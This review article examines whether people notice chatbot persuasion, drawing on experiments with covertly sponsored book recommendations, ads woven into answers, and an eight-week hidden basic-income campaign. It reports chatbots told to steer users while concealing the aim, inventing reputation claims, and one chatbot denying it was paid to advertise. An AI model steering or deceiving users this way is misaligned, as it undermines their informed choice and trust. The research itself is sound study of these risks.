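# Whether people notice when a chatbot is persuading them, and why dense factual claims persuade even when some are wrong

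## What it means to notice persuasion, and how experiments measure it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to write fluent replies on almost any subject. People mostly treat them as a source of help. Jones, Wong and colleagues report in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance.

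The same chatbot can also argue a case. Whoever runs it writes its system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see, and can use them to make the model promote a book or a policy. Experiments have shown that a single conversation of this kind can change what people believe and choose. Researchers are less sure whether people can tell when this is happening, and why replies full of factual claims persuade so well even when some of the claims are wrong.

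### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Psychologists use the word persuasion broadly. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) define it as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. An attitude is a general evaluation of a person, an object or an issue. This definition includes changes that nobody intended, as when a bus timetable makes a reader think better of the bus. Persuading differs from informing in its aim. Someone who informs wants the listener to end up with true and useful beliefs, whatever the listener then decides, while a persuader wants one particular decision. *Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper by Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) on how people guard against being misinformed, describes the resulting conflict of interest. The listener hopes for the truth, but the speaker does best to choose whatever information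 is most likely to produce the intended effect, whether or not it is true.

In overt persuasion, a chatbot openly argues for a position, whether or not anyone told the user beforehand. In covert persuasion, the chatbot has instructions to hide its aim or has a slant that the user has no reason to expect. Charges of manipulation usually concern covert persuasion.

Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But most people also count nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, and these are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad argues that the intention is hidden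 rather than the influence, so a manipulator is someone who projects aims other than the real ones. This definition still excludes a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager's aim is obvious. Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target's beliefs, emotions or attention to fall short of some standard. For example, the target might believe something false or focus on something that matters little to the choice at hand.

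The hidden-intention view fits chatbots well, because the counterexamples mostly involve pressure and a chatbot that recommends a novel in a friendly tone applies little of it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) adopt this view in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, where they write that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. On this view, a user detects persuasion when they recognize that the chatbot was steering them. A shopper can see that a chatbot is praising a book and still not know that somebody paid for the praise.

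A chatbot can steer people using only true statements. Suppose a town is about to vote on a tram line, and a resident asks a chatbot how the tram worked out in the next town. Passenger numbers there rose by 30% in the first year, but the line opened two years late and cost 50% more than planned. A chatbot instructed to win votes for the tram accurately reports the rise in passengers and leaves out the rest. One working for the other side reports only the delay and the overspend, also accurately. Both are using one-sided framing, which means selecting or stressing facts that favour one side, even if each fact is true. A fact-checker who went through the replies claim by claim would find no errors in either.

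Wording can slant even a single fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. One defence of a surgeon who prefers the first wording is that every surgeon must use some wording. The encyclopedia compares this to a packed subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Chatbots are in the surgeon's position because any answer of reasonable length leaves things out. This is a large part of why persuasion is difficult to detect. The resident in the tram example has no second answer to compare the first with, and would find omissions in an honest answer too.

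### The standard experiment and its units

Most of what researchers know about chatbot persuasion comes from one experimental design. Participants, usually paid, rate how strongly they agree with a statement, talk with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for instance, the rating was the average of three items on a scale from 0 to 100, and the persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

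People's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, so a before-and-after change can't measure persuasion by itself. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues had this group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. If agreement rises from 40 to 53 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 42 in the comparison group, the persuasive effect is 11 points, because 2 of the 13 points would have appeared anyway. Random assignment makes it reasonable to treat the groups as alike in everything except the conversation.

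Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were studying notices, so their control group talked with the same persuasive chatbot as everyone else but saw no notice. Opinion in that group moved by 12.6 points. This is a raw before-and-after change that includes any drift in opinion the chatbot didn't cause, so it is not directly comparable with an effect measured against people who had a neutral chat.

Studies report effects in percentage points or in standard deviations. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 30% is ten percentage points, even though it is also a 50% increase. Researchers use them to report either a shift in average agreement on a 0–100 scale or a change in the share of people who choose something, such as a sponsored book. A ten-point shift in average agreement might mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved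 by fifty.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. When the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the middle. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation puts studies with different scales on a common footing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, express their results in several units, which makes them a useful key:

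| Chatbot's approach | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Percentage points in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 |

The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A shift of half a point on a five-point scale could swing 21 votes in a hundred because of how the votes were counted. The vote figure comes from a single question about a monthly payment of $1,500, and Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against the proposal. Someone who went from neutral to mild support therefore moved one step on the scale and added a whole vote. The number of votes gained depends on how many people are near the dividing line, so the same conversion from scale points to votes does not apply to other topics.

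### Measuring whether people noticed

Detection has no agreed yardstick. Researchers have used three, and they do not measure quite the same thing.

Average suspicion is the gentlest measure. After the conversations, all participants rate statements, such as one saying that the chatbot was "trying to persuade" them, and the researchers compare the average with that of people whose chatbot was not instructed to persuade. Velez and colleagues found a gap of 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The comparison group is a strength because it shows how much suspicion people feel anyway, but an average does not show how many people noticed. A gap of 0.13 could mean that 13 people in every 100 became one point more suspicious, or that about 3 in 100 went from complete trust to complete suspicion.

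Experiments can measure whether people notice persuasion by asking a yes-or-no question and counting those who say yes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people who had just chosen an e-book whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. The count is easy to interpret, but some people may say yes only because they distrust chatbots in general.

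To measure correct identification, Salvi and colleagues asked everyone who reported bias to name the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the proportion of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Because the score combines how many people report bias with how accurately they name sponsored books, very different groups can get the same result. Suppose 25 shoppers in 100 report bias, and 80% of the books they name are sponsored. The score for the whole group is 20%. If all 100 reported bias and named books at random, the score would also be about 20%, because one book in five was sponsored. Salvi and colleagues also report the two parts separately, which lets readers distinguish these cases.

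A detection rate means very little without a false alarm rate, which is the share of users who report bias or persuasion when their chatbot was not steering them. Suppose 100 people talk with a chatbot that is steering them, and 40 report bias, a detection rate of 40%. Another 100 talk with a neutral chatbot. If 10 of them also report bias, some people in the first group are clearly noticing the steering. If 38 do, people are suspicious of chatbots in general and can barely tell the two kinds apart.

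A rough correction for false alarms assumes that a share *p* of the steered users truly notice the bias, and that the rest report bias at the same rate *f* as users of the neutral chatbot. The overall rate of reports is then *h* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*h* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). If *h* is 40%, then *p* is 0.30/0.90, or 33%, with 10% false alarms, and 0.02/0.62, or about 3%, with 38% false alarms.

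False alarms also affect how far a single report of bias can be trusted outside the laboratory, where most chatbots may be doing nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have a chatbot that steers them. Using the more favourable numbers, 40 of those 100 users would report bias, and so would 90 of the other 900. Fewer than a third of the 130 reports would be correct.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a related false alarm rate, for remembering a label. Among people who had seen a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but 29.5% of those who had seen no label also reported remembering one. Salvi and colleagues have no equivalent figure for steering. Every group in their experiment, including the one with an ordinary search page, saw sponsored books near the top of the list, so nobody who reported bias was strictly wrong.

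Asking people whether they suspect something can also make them suspect it. Hackenburg and colleagues chose not to ask participants whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI, because most took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. Velez and colleagues' participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. People chatting at home get no such hint, so these experiments may well overstate how much they would notice.

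### Why noticing might matter: persuasion knowledge

Noticing persuasion matters partly because people who notice it may defend themselves against it. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, criticised earlier research for ignoring what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. They called this persuasion knowledge. For example, a flat-hunter uses it when they read "cosy" in an estate agent's listing and expect the flat to be small.

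*Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as an understanding of common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. This knowledge only helps people who realise they need to apply it. Most people learned those tactics from advertisements and salespeople, and a numbered list of statistics doesn't look like an advertisement or a sales pitch. On this theory, a fact-heavy chatbot should be persuasive as long as users take it for a reference work. The theory also predicts that the effect should shrink once users learn what the chatbot is for, so researchers have tested intent disclosure, a notice stating what the chatbot has been instructed to persuade the user of. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that a notice changes people's reactions when it reveals an intention they did not know of, and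 adds little when the intention was already obvious.

People who notice persuasion do not always resist it. *Beyond Skepticism* found in four studies that thinking about persuasion can make a persuader seem more credible. This could also happen with a chatbot, because a user who realises that it is making a case might still give it credit for using evidence. A low detection rate therefore does not automatically explain a large persuasive effect.

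### Why many claims might persuade: two routes

Petty and Cacioppo explained persuasion by distinguishing two routes, neither of which depends on whether people notice they are being persuaded. On the central route, a person thinks carefully about the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, a person relies on a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive source, and gives the arguments little scrutiny. The routes are ends of a continuum, and a person's place on it depends on motivation and ability. For example, one citizen might judge a tax reform plan by going to the library, consulting tax attorneys and recalculating the family's taxes under the new rules, while another might accept it because the Treasury Secretary proposed it. Even a citizen who cares a lot may have to rely on cues for lack of time or knowledge. Attitudes that come from careful thought should last longer and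 better resist counterarguments.

Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments among the peripheral cues. In an experiment they published in 1984, readers who were apparently relying on shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, connect this result with a rule of thumb that length implies strength. Judging the quality of an argument takes effort, so readers who follow the rule tend not to notice whether the arguments are good. For readers with a personal stake in the issue, the effect of extra arguments depended on the quality of those arguments.

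The finding is less solid than its fame suggests. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had reported nearly the opposite pattern. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss something else were swayed by the communicator's likability but not by the number of arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes a study that again compared nine arguments with three, and raised the stakes by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. The study used arguments of moderate quality and found no significant main effect.

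These results can be partly reconciled. Six good arguments contain more reasons than two, so they should move a careful reader further. The number of arguments can therefore work through either route, and evidence that more claims persuade more does not show which one is at work. The chatbot studies have the same ambiguity. In them, information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, predicts how far opinions move. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons and say that their data cannot separate them: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a given listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

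The two-route theory predicts that when a chatbot makes many factual claims, inattentive users will be impressed by the number of claims, whether or not they are true. Attentive users should respond to the quality of the arguments, so many weak arguments should do little to persuade them. But in these experiments, quality means how convincing an argument is to someone who thinks about it, not how accurate it is. An invented statistic with a plausible source is a strong argument to a reader who cannot check it, so careful thought protects against false claims only when the reader also knows something about the subject.

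### Vigilance or belief by default

There is an older dispute about whether people catch false claims at all. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have mental mechanisms for vigilance towards what others tell them. Their reasoning is partly evolutionary. If listeners could not protect themselves, speakers with other interests would mislead them so often that listening would stop being worthwhile. People can be vigilant and still trust others a good deal. Pedestrians on a crowded street, for example, walk close to strangers without fear while loosely monitoring where everyone is heading, and they pay more attention when someone starts to weave about. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews experimental evidence that people check messages against their background beliefs and adjust their trust to the competence and benevolence of the source. A later paper, *How Good Are We At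 Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), adds that these mechanisms lead people to reject messages that clash with what they already believe.

By contrast, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory, which dates from 2014, that people presume honesty unless something gives them cause to stop. Most communication is honest, so the presumption is usually right and saves a lot of work, but it also means people sometimes believe liars. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for IAI, Levine imagines a world in which nobody could take honesty for granted, and calls having to assess every piece of information an unthinkable burden.

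An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seems to support the idea that people believe statements by default. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a distraction interrupted the signal, people tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted the statement first and then missed the chance to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite a later experiment that used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found that the automatic acceptance disappeared.

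In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival on which people judge honesty from whatever information is available, and conclude that the theories agree on many predictions about behaviour. A difference could show when a chatbot makes dozens of claims in a few minutes. If people are vigilant, false claims should make the chatbot less persuasive, at least on topics the user knows about. It should then have a truth advantage, meaning that it persuades more when it argues for something true than for something false. If people believe by default, they should accept the false claims along with the true ones until a contradiction or a revealed motive makes them suspicious. Levine developed truth-default theory for humans talking with humans, so applying it to software is an extension.

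Vigilance is also weak here because it relies on signs of competence and goodwill, and a chatbot that is fluent and polite and gives many figures shows both. On an unfamiliar topic, users have few beliefs that a false claim would contradict.

Users might learn from experience which chatbots to trust. Jones and colleagues point out that the standard experiment gives them no chance to do so, because each participant has only one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Such experiments exaggerate how persuasive chatbots are in daily life if people are good at this kind of learning, but understate it if people come to trust familiar chatbots regardless of their accuracy.

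## A shopping assistant that steers buyers to sponsored books

People should be most likely to notice a chatbot's steering when they shop, because most adults have dealt with advertising all their lives. Salvi and colleagues tested this in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who read e-books at least one or two days a week. About three quarters of them used an AI assistant at least several times a week. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and picked one to receive after the study.

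A fifth of the books shoppers saw were sponsored. Software picked these at random, so on average they were as good as the others and suited the shopper equally well. Without any promotion, about 20% of shoppers should have chosen a sponsored book.

### Five ways to sell a book

One group used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top, much as Amazon does. The other four groups told a chatbot what they wanted to read, and it answered each request with five matching books, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek v3.2.

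The four chatbots differed in how they presented those books:

- The placement chat put the sponsored book first, but showed the original catalogue description for every book.
- In the persuasive chat, the model wrote its own recommendation for each book. It had instructions to push the sponsored one strongly and to keep quiet about the sponsorship.
- The labelled chat pushed just as hard, but shoppers got a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label marked those books.
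- In the concealed chat, the model had instructions to persuade without arousing suspicion.

The persuasive and concealed chats both count as covert persuasion, since neither revealed the sponsorship. Unlike the concealed chat, the persuasive chat had no limit on how enthusiastic it could sound.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Named books that really were sponsored | Detection score |
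|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Placement chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference in itself, and the 4.4-point gap between the search page and the placement chat could easily be chance. When the model had instructions to persuade, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, 34.4 percentage points more than in the placement chat. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

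The label and the warning together lowered the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so they may still have helped. The comparison is slightly less reliable because the labelled group took part in a second study, two to three weeks after the first. But even a fall of 15.2 points would have left 46% of shoppers with a sponsored book, far more than in the placement chat. This counts somewhat against the idea that a notice works when it reveals an intention people did not know of. Shoppers had no other way to learn about the sponsorship, and most of those who did learn of it followed the advice anyway.

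### What the shoppers noticed

In the persuasive chat, 22.3% of shoppers said afterwards that they had noticed bias, and 80.1% of the books they named as favoured were sponsored. Multiplying the two figures gives the detection score of 17.9%. The score is low almost entirely because so few shoppers noticed the steering. Perfect naming by those who reported bias would have raised it only to 22.3%, while it would have reached 80.1% if every shopper had reported bias and named the books as accurately as this group did.

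Naming the favourite was not very hard, though, because the chatbot praised one book in five far more warmly than the rest. A shopper who thought it just had strong tastes could have named the same book as one who suspected a sponsor. The high naming score shows that people who reported bias could tell which book the chatbot favoured, but not that they knew why.

It is also unclear how many of the 22.3% would have reported bias whatever the chatbot did. Measuring that false alarm rate would have required a chatbot that wrote its own recommendations but had no sponsored book to promote. The closest comparison is the placement chat, where 43 of 403 users (10.7%) reported bias, as did 47 of 402 on the search page.

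The true false alarm rate could be higher or lower than 10.7%. The figure is too high if some of the 43 had noticed that certain books always came first, because they were right to call that bias. Some probably had, since 37.6% of the books they named were sponsored and guessing would give about 20%. But the figure may be too low because the placement chat showed only catalogue text, and an honest assistant that warmly recommended one book over four others might have struck more people as biased.

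If we take 10.7% as the false alarm rate anyway, the correction described earlier puts the share of shoppers who truly noticed at (0.223 − 0.107)/(1 − 0.107), or 13%, in the persuasive chat and at 4% in the concealed chat.

The naming scores give a second estimate of how many shoppers noticed the steering. It assumes that those who truly noticed always named sponsored books, and that the others who reported bias guessed, with a 20% chance of being right. On those assumptions, about three quarters of those who reported bias in the persuasive chat truly noticed, or 17% of all its users. The same calculation gives 9% for the concealed chat, twice the first estimate, but only 59 people reported bias there, so neither figure is precise. So in the persuasive chat, roughly one in seven shoppers noticed the steering, while six in ten chose a sponsored book.

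Everyone in the labelled chat group had received a warning, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't take it into account when they judged the chatbot's advice. The wording of the question may also have contributed. A shopper who has been told that a chatbot will promote certain books may not think of the promotion as bias, and would answer no despite knowing about it. If so, the detection score of 35.1% understates how many people were aware of the promotion. The label's small effect on choices would then be more striking, because more people would have known about the sponsorship and chosen the book anyway.

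### Why hiding the aim cost persuasive power

Salvi and colleagues also studied which sales techniques the models used. They listed eleven, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing, and had three language models look for them in the book descriptions from 1,207 conversations. They counted a technique as present only when all three models agreed. They then compared how often each technique appeared in descriptions of sponsored and non-sponsored books.

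In the persuasive chat, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They tied a sponsored book to the shopper's tastes 65 points more often. They also more often made plausible-sounding claims about its reputation that had no basis in the catalogue (43 points) and appealed to its popularity (33 points). Outright falsehoods, such as an invented award, were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

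Caveats and warnings appeared 55 points more often in the descriptions of non-sponsored books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested appeared 42 points more often. The text about a sponsored book was on average 67 words longer.

A fact-checker would have caught little of this, because most of it is one-sided framing, as in the tram example. A shopper reading a dull sentence about a novel can't tell that the same model could have made it sound wonderful. The descriptions of sponsored books also scored lower on a measure of analytical language, so a chatbot evidently doesn't need a lot of facts to sell a novel. Salvi and colleagues point out that this result differs from earlier work, in which AI persuaded people mainly through analytical, evidence-based argument.

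Talking down the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues estimated that shoppers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated both alike. The corresponding differences were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the shopper's tastes. Superlatives made no measurable difference, probably because almost every conversation was full of them.

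These are correlations. The models selected techniques during each conversation, so a shopper who was already warming to the sponsored book may have led the model to use a certain technique more. The figure for flat descriptions needs particular care, because human coders agreed least often about what counted as one.

In the concealed chat, the models cut back on the very techniques that went with success:

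| Difference between sponsored and other books | Persuasive chat | Concealed chat |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the shopper's tastes (more often for sponsored books) | 65 points | 33 points |
| Caveats and warnings (more often for other books) | 55 points | 38 points |
| Flat descriptions (more often for other books) | 42 points | 8 points |
| Extra words about sponsored books | 67 | 29 |

The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points, from 61.2% to 40.7%. Differences in the eleven techniques statistically account for 11.8 of those points, and only 1.7 points remained unexplained once Salvi and colleagues added measures of wording and length. The most likely reason for the drop is that the chatbot persuaded people by treating the books unequally, which also reveals that it is persuading them. A model that has to look impartial must say something interesting about the other books,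 and some shoppers will then choose one of them.

Concealment reduced the persuasive effect, relative to the placement chat, from 34.4 points to 13.8, or by about 60%. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the effect of political argument by a much larger share. Reports of bias fell to 14.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate in the placement chat. A seller who mainly wanted sales would do better with open enthusiasm, but one who was afraid of getting caught might accept 14 extra sponsored choices per 100 shoppers with almost no extra suspicion.

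### Whether buyers regretted their choice

Once they had chosen, participants could keep the book or give it up for one dollar. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and none of the differences between groups was significant. If the chatbot had merely worn people down, those it had persuaded should have been more likely to take the money. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced real conviction.

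That conclusion is too generous. More than 60% of every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a trial run almost everyone took the cash when offered two dollars. The persuaded shoppers valued their books about as much as other shoppers did, but neither group valued them highly. People who only mildly want any of five novels have little reason to examine the advice they get, and lose little by following it.

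The researchers then told participants what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. The share who kept the book fell by 5.2 percentage points in the persuasive chat and by 1.2 points on the search page, where the change could be due to chance. The 5.2-point drop is small partly because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book in the persuasive chat, 26 (about one in six) now gave it up, compared with 10 of about 133 on the search page.

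Some of this regret had nothing to do with the persuasion. In the placement chat, 14 of about 122 people gave up their book after the debriefing, although that chatbot had not argued for anything. Perhaps they disliked learning that a chatbot had sponsors. The labelled group is harder to explain, because the share who kept their book fell by 5.0 points although they already knew about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, was much more informative to them than the labels.

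The experiment offers little evidence about purchases where bad advice does harm. All five books matched the shopper's request and the sponsored one was picked at random, so a reader who followed the chatbot may well have enjoyed the book as much as any other. People choosing a loan or a laptop would have more to lose and might check the advice more carefully. But Salvi and colleagues expect a real advertiser to do better than their chatbot, because it could match its products to each customer's tastes.

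Models will recommend a worse deal if an operator nudges them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (Wu et al., 2026) tested 23 leading models and found that most recommended a sponsored flight costing roughly twice as much as the alternative. When the user briefly asked for a table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. This fits the pattern in the book experiment, because a table has the same columns for every product and leaves less room to undersell the alternatives. Asking for a table out of habit would also protect people who don't suspect anything. No human shoppers took part, so the effect on what people buy is unknown.

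### Advertisements woven into ordinary answers

The book buyers knew they were shopping, but Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied people who were using a chatbot for other purposes. The researchers told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, then had them use it for everyday tasks such as reviewing a film, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Participants typically sent about 20 messages in half an hour.

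Some participants used a chatbot without advertising. For the rest, software identified the conversation's topic, built a profile of the user and picked a product to match, and the model then worked the product into its answer. A user who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. In the labelled version, a blue "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of every answer that contained an advertisement. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, so there were six groups of only about 30 people each.

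Of the people who had the labelled version, 29 (49%) missed the label. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe them as people who did not notice the advertising language, but the survey question was about the "Sponsored" icon. The products themselves came up nearly eight times in an average conversation. Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of those who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but many didn't think of them as advertisements. One participant noticed mentions of Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy.

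Unlike in the book experiment, where few people reported that anything was wrong, people here noticed the product but didn't recognize the motive behind it. If manipulation means hiding an intention, the advertising worked as covert persuasion even though the brand names were visible.

Users of the GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements rated their chatbot as more credible, helpful, convincing and relevant than users of any other version did, including the one without advertisements. Some of them mistook the advertising links for references and credited the chatbot with using good sources. A link to a seller can evidently make an answer look well researched, at least to someone who doesn't follow it, and only seven participants clicked on any link in the answers.

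The labelled GPT-4o version got lower ratings than the unlabelled one on every scale, but higher ratings than the version without advertisements for helpfulness and credibility.

Tang and Shin write that many users preferred the answers with advertisements, but each participant used only one chatbot, so this preference is a difference between the average ratings of small groups. The pattern did not hold for GPT-3.5, whose unlabelled advertisements left people with the worst opinion of the products. The study relied on what participants said about being influenced, so it can't show how much the advertisements changed what anyone bought.

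Survey participants viewed advertising differently. They called it manipulative and intrusive, and some felt tricked. They reacted much more strongly than the debriefed book buyers, but unlike the buyers, they could condemn the practice without giving anything up.

About 18 people questioned the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to leave them out, while only four clicked on the "Sponsored" link. One user accused it of being a "spokesbot" for a brand. Another asked whether someone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. It is natural to ask a chatbot about its motives, but the answer comes from the same model that is doing the advertising.

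### What real chatbots now carry

Some of Tang and colleagues' participants recognised the advertising because they knew that other chatbots didn't do it. That clue is becoming less reliable as more chatbots carry advertisements. Microsoft put them in Bing Chat in 2023, and *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports on advertising inside Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising.

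These advertisements differ from the ones in the experiments. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) states that they appear only on the Free and Go plans, are always clearly labelled, stay separate from the answers and do not influence them. As of May, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) had found no publicly documented system that auctioned space inside the text of an answer. ChatGPT's advertising is therefore closer to the placement chat, which changed few shoppers' choices, than to the persuasive one.

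The comparison holds only while the answers are independent of the advertisers, and users can't check that. If most shoppers fail to notice a chatbot that pushes one book as hard as it can, they are unlikely to notice a slight lean towards an advertiser. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour, and a rule that separates recommending products from selling them.

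Advertisements can also appear in a chatbot's answer even if its maker sells none. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, fetch information from outside tools, and a few of these tools return paid advertisements along with the information. Pouryousef and Montazer (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, found advertisements on 0.57% of the 101,363 openly accessible tool servers they examined. Only 9.3% of those advertisements were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and the model may leave that label out of its answer.

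## A chatbot that quietly argued one side for eight weeks

For several hours on 14 May 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the discredited claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organised extermination. Many of the people who got these replies had asked about something else, including a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs Grok on the social network X, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that had made Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

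Users easily noticed this because South Africa has nothing to do with a question about baseball. It would be harder to notice a chatbot that waited until someone raised a related subject and then added a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues tested that method in the summer of 2026.

### How the chatbot brought up basic income

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for a chatbot platform built to work like ChatGPT. People who already used another AI model could import a file of their preferences. Most persuasion experiments have no period of ordinary use, but these participants spent four weeks using the platform for everyday purposes, including paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over that time.

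In early August, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to one of two chatbots for the next eight weeks. Of these users, 1,738 had an unmodified chatbot. The other 1,422 had one with an extra instruction, headed "Private confidential goals", to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income. When a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, the model had to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted.

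For example, someone who asked whether bookkeeping was a safe career might get a useful answer that ended with a sentence on how a basic income would protect people whose jobs disappear. A second model checked for closing paragraphs where the mention seemed forced, and the software deleted those before the user saw them.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment that their products might cause.

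At the end of September, participants answered three questions about basic income. Some of those with the unmodified chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation about it, while everyone else chatted about autumn. All of them then answered the questions again. The researchers could therefore compare covert and overt persuasion on the same topic, with people from the same sample.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, against 0.36 for the single overt conversation.

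The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, and the estimated gain of 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote could be from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The effect also didn't build up over time. The researchers asked one of the questions every week and found no detectable effect in any of the seven weekly surveys, which counts against the worry that a familiar chatbot can gradually change people's minds.

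### Few openings

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. The average user in the covert group had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, and so saw roughly two mentions. Forty percent of the group never saw one.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the topic. The researchers then gave all participants, including those with the unmodified chatbot, a daily economics story and suggested conversation topics about money and the economy. They estimate that reaching the final share of people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

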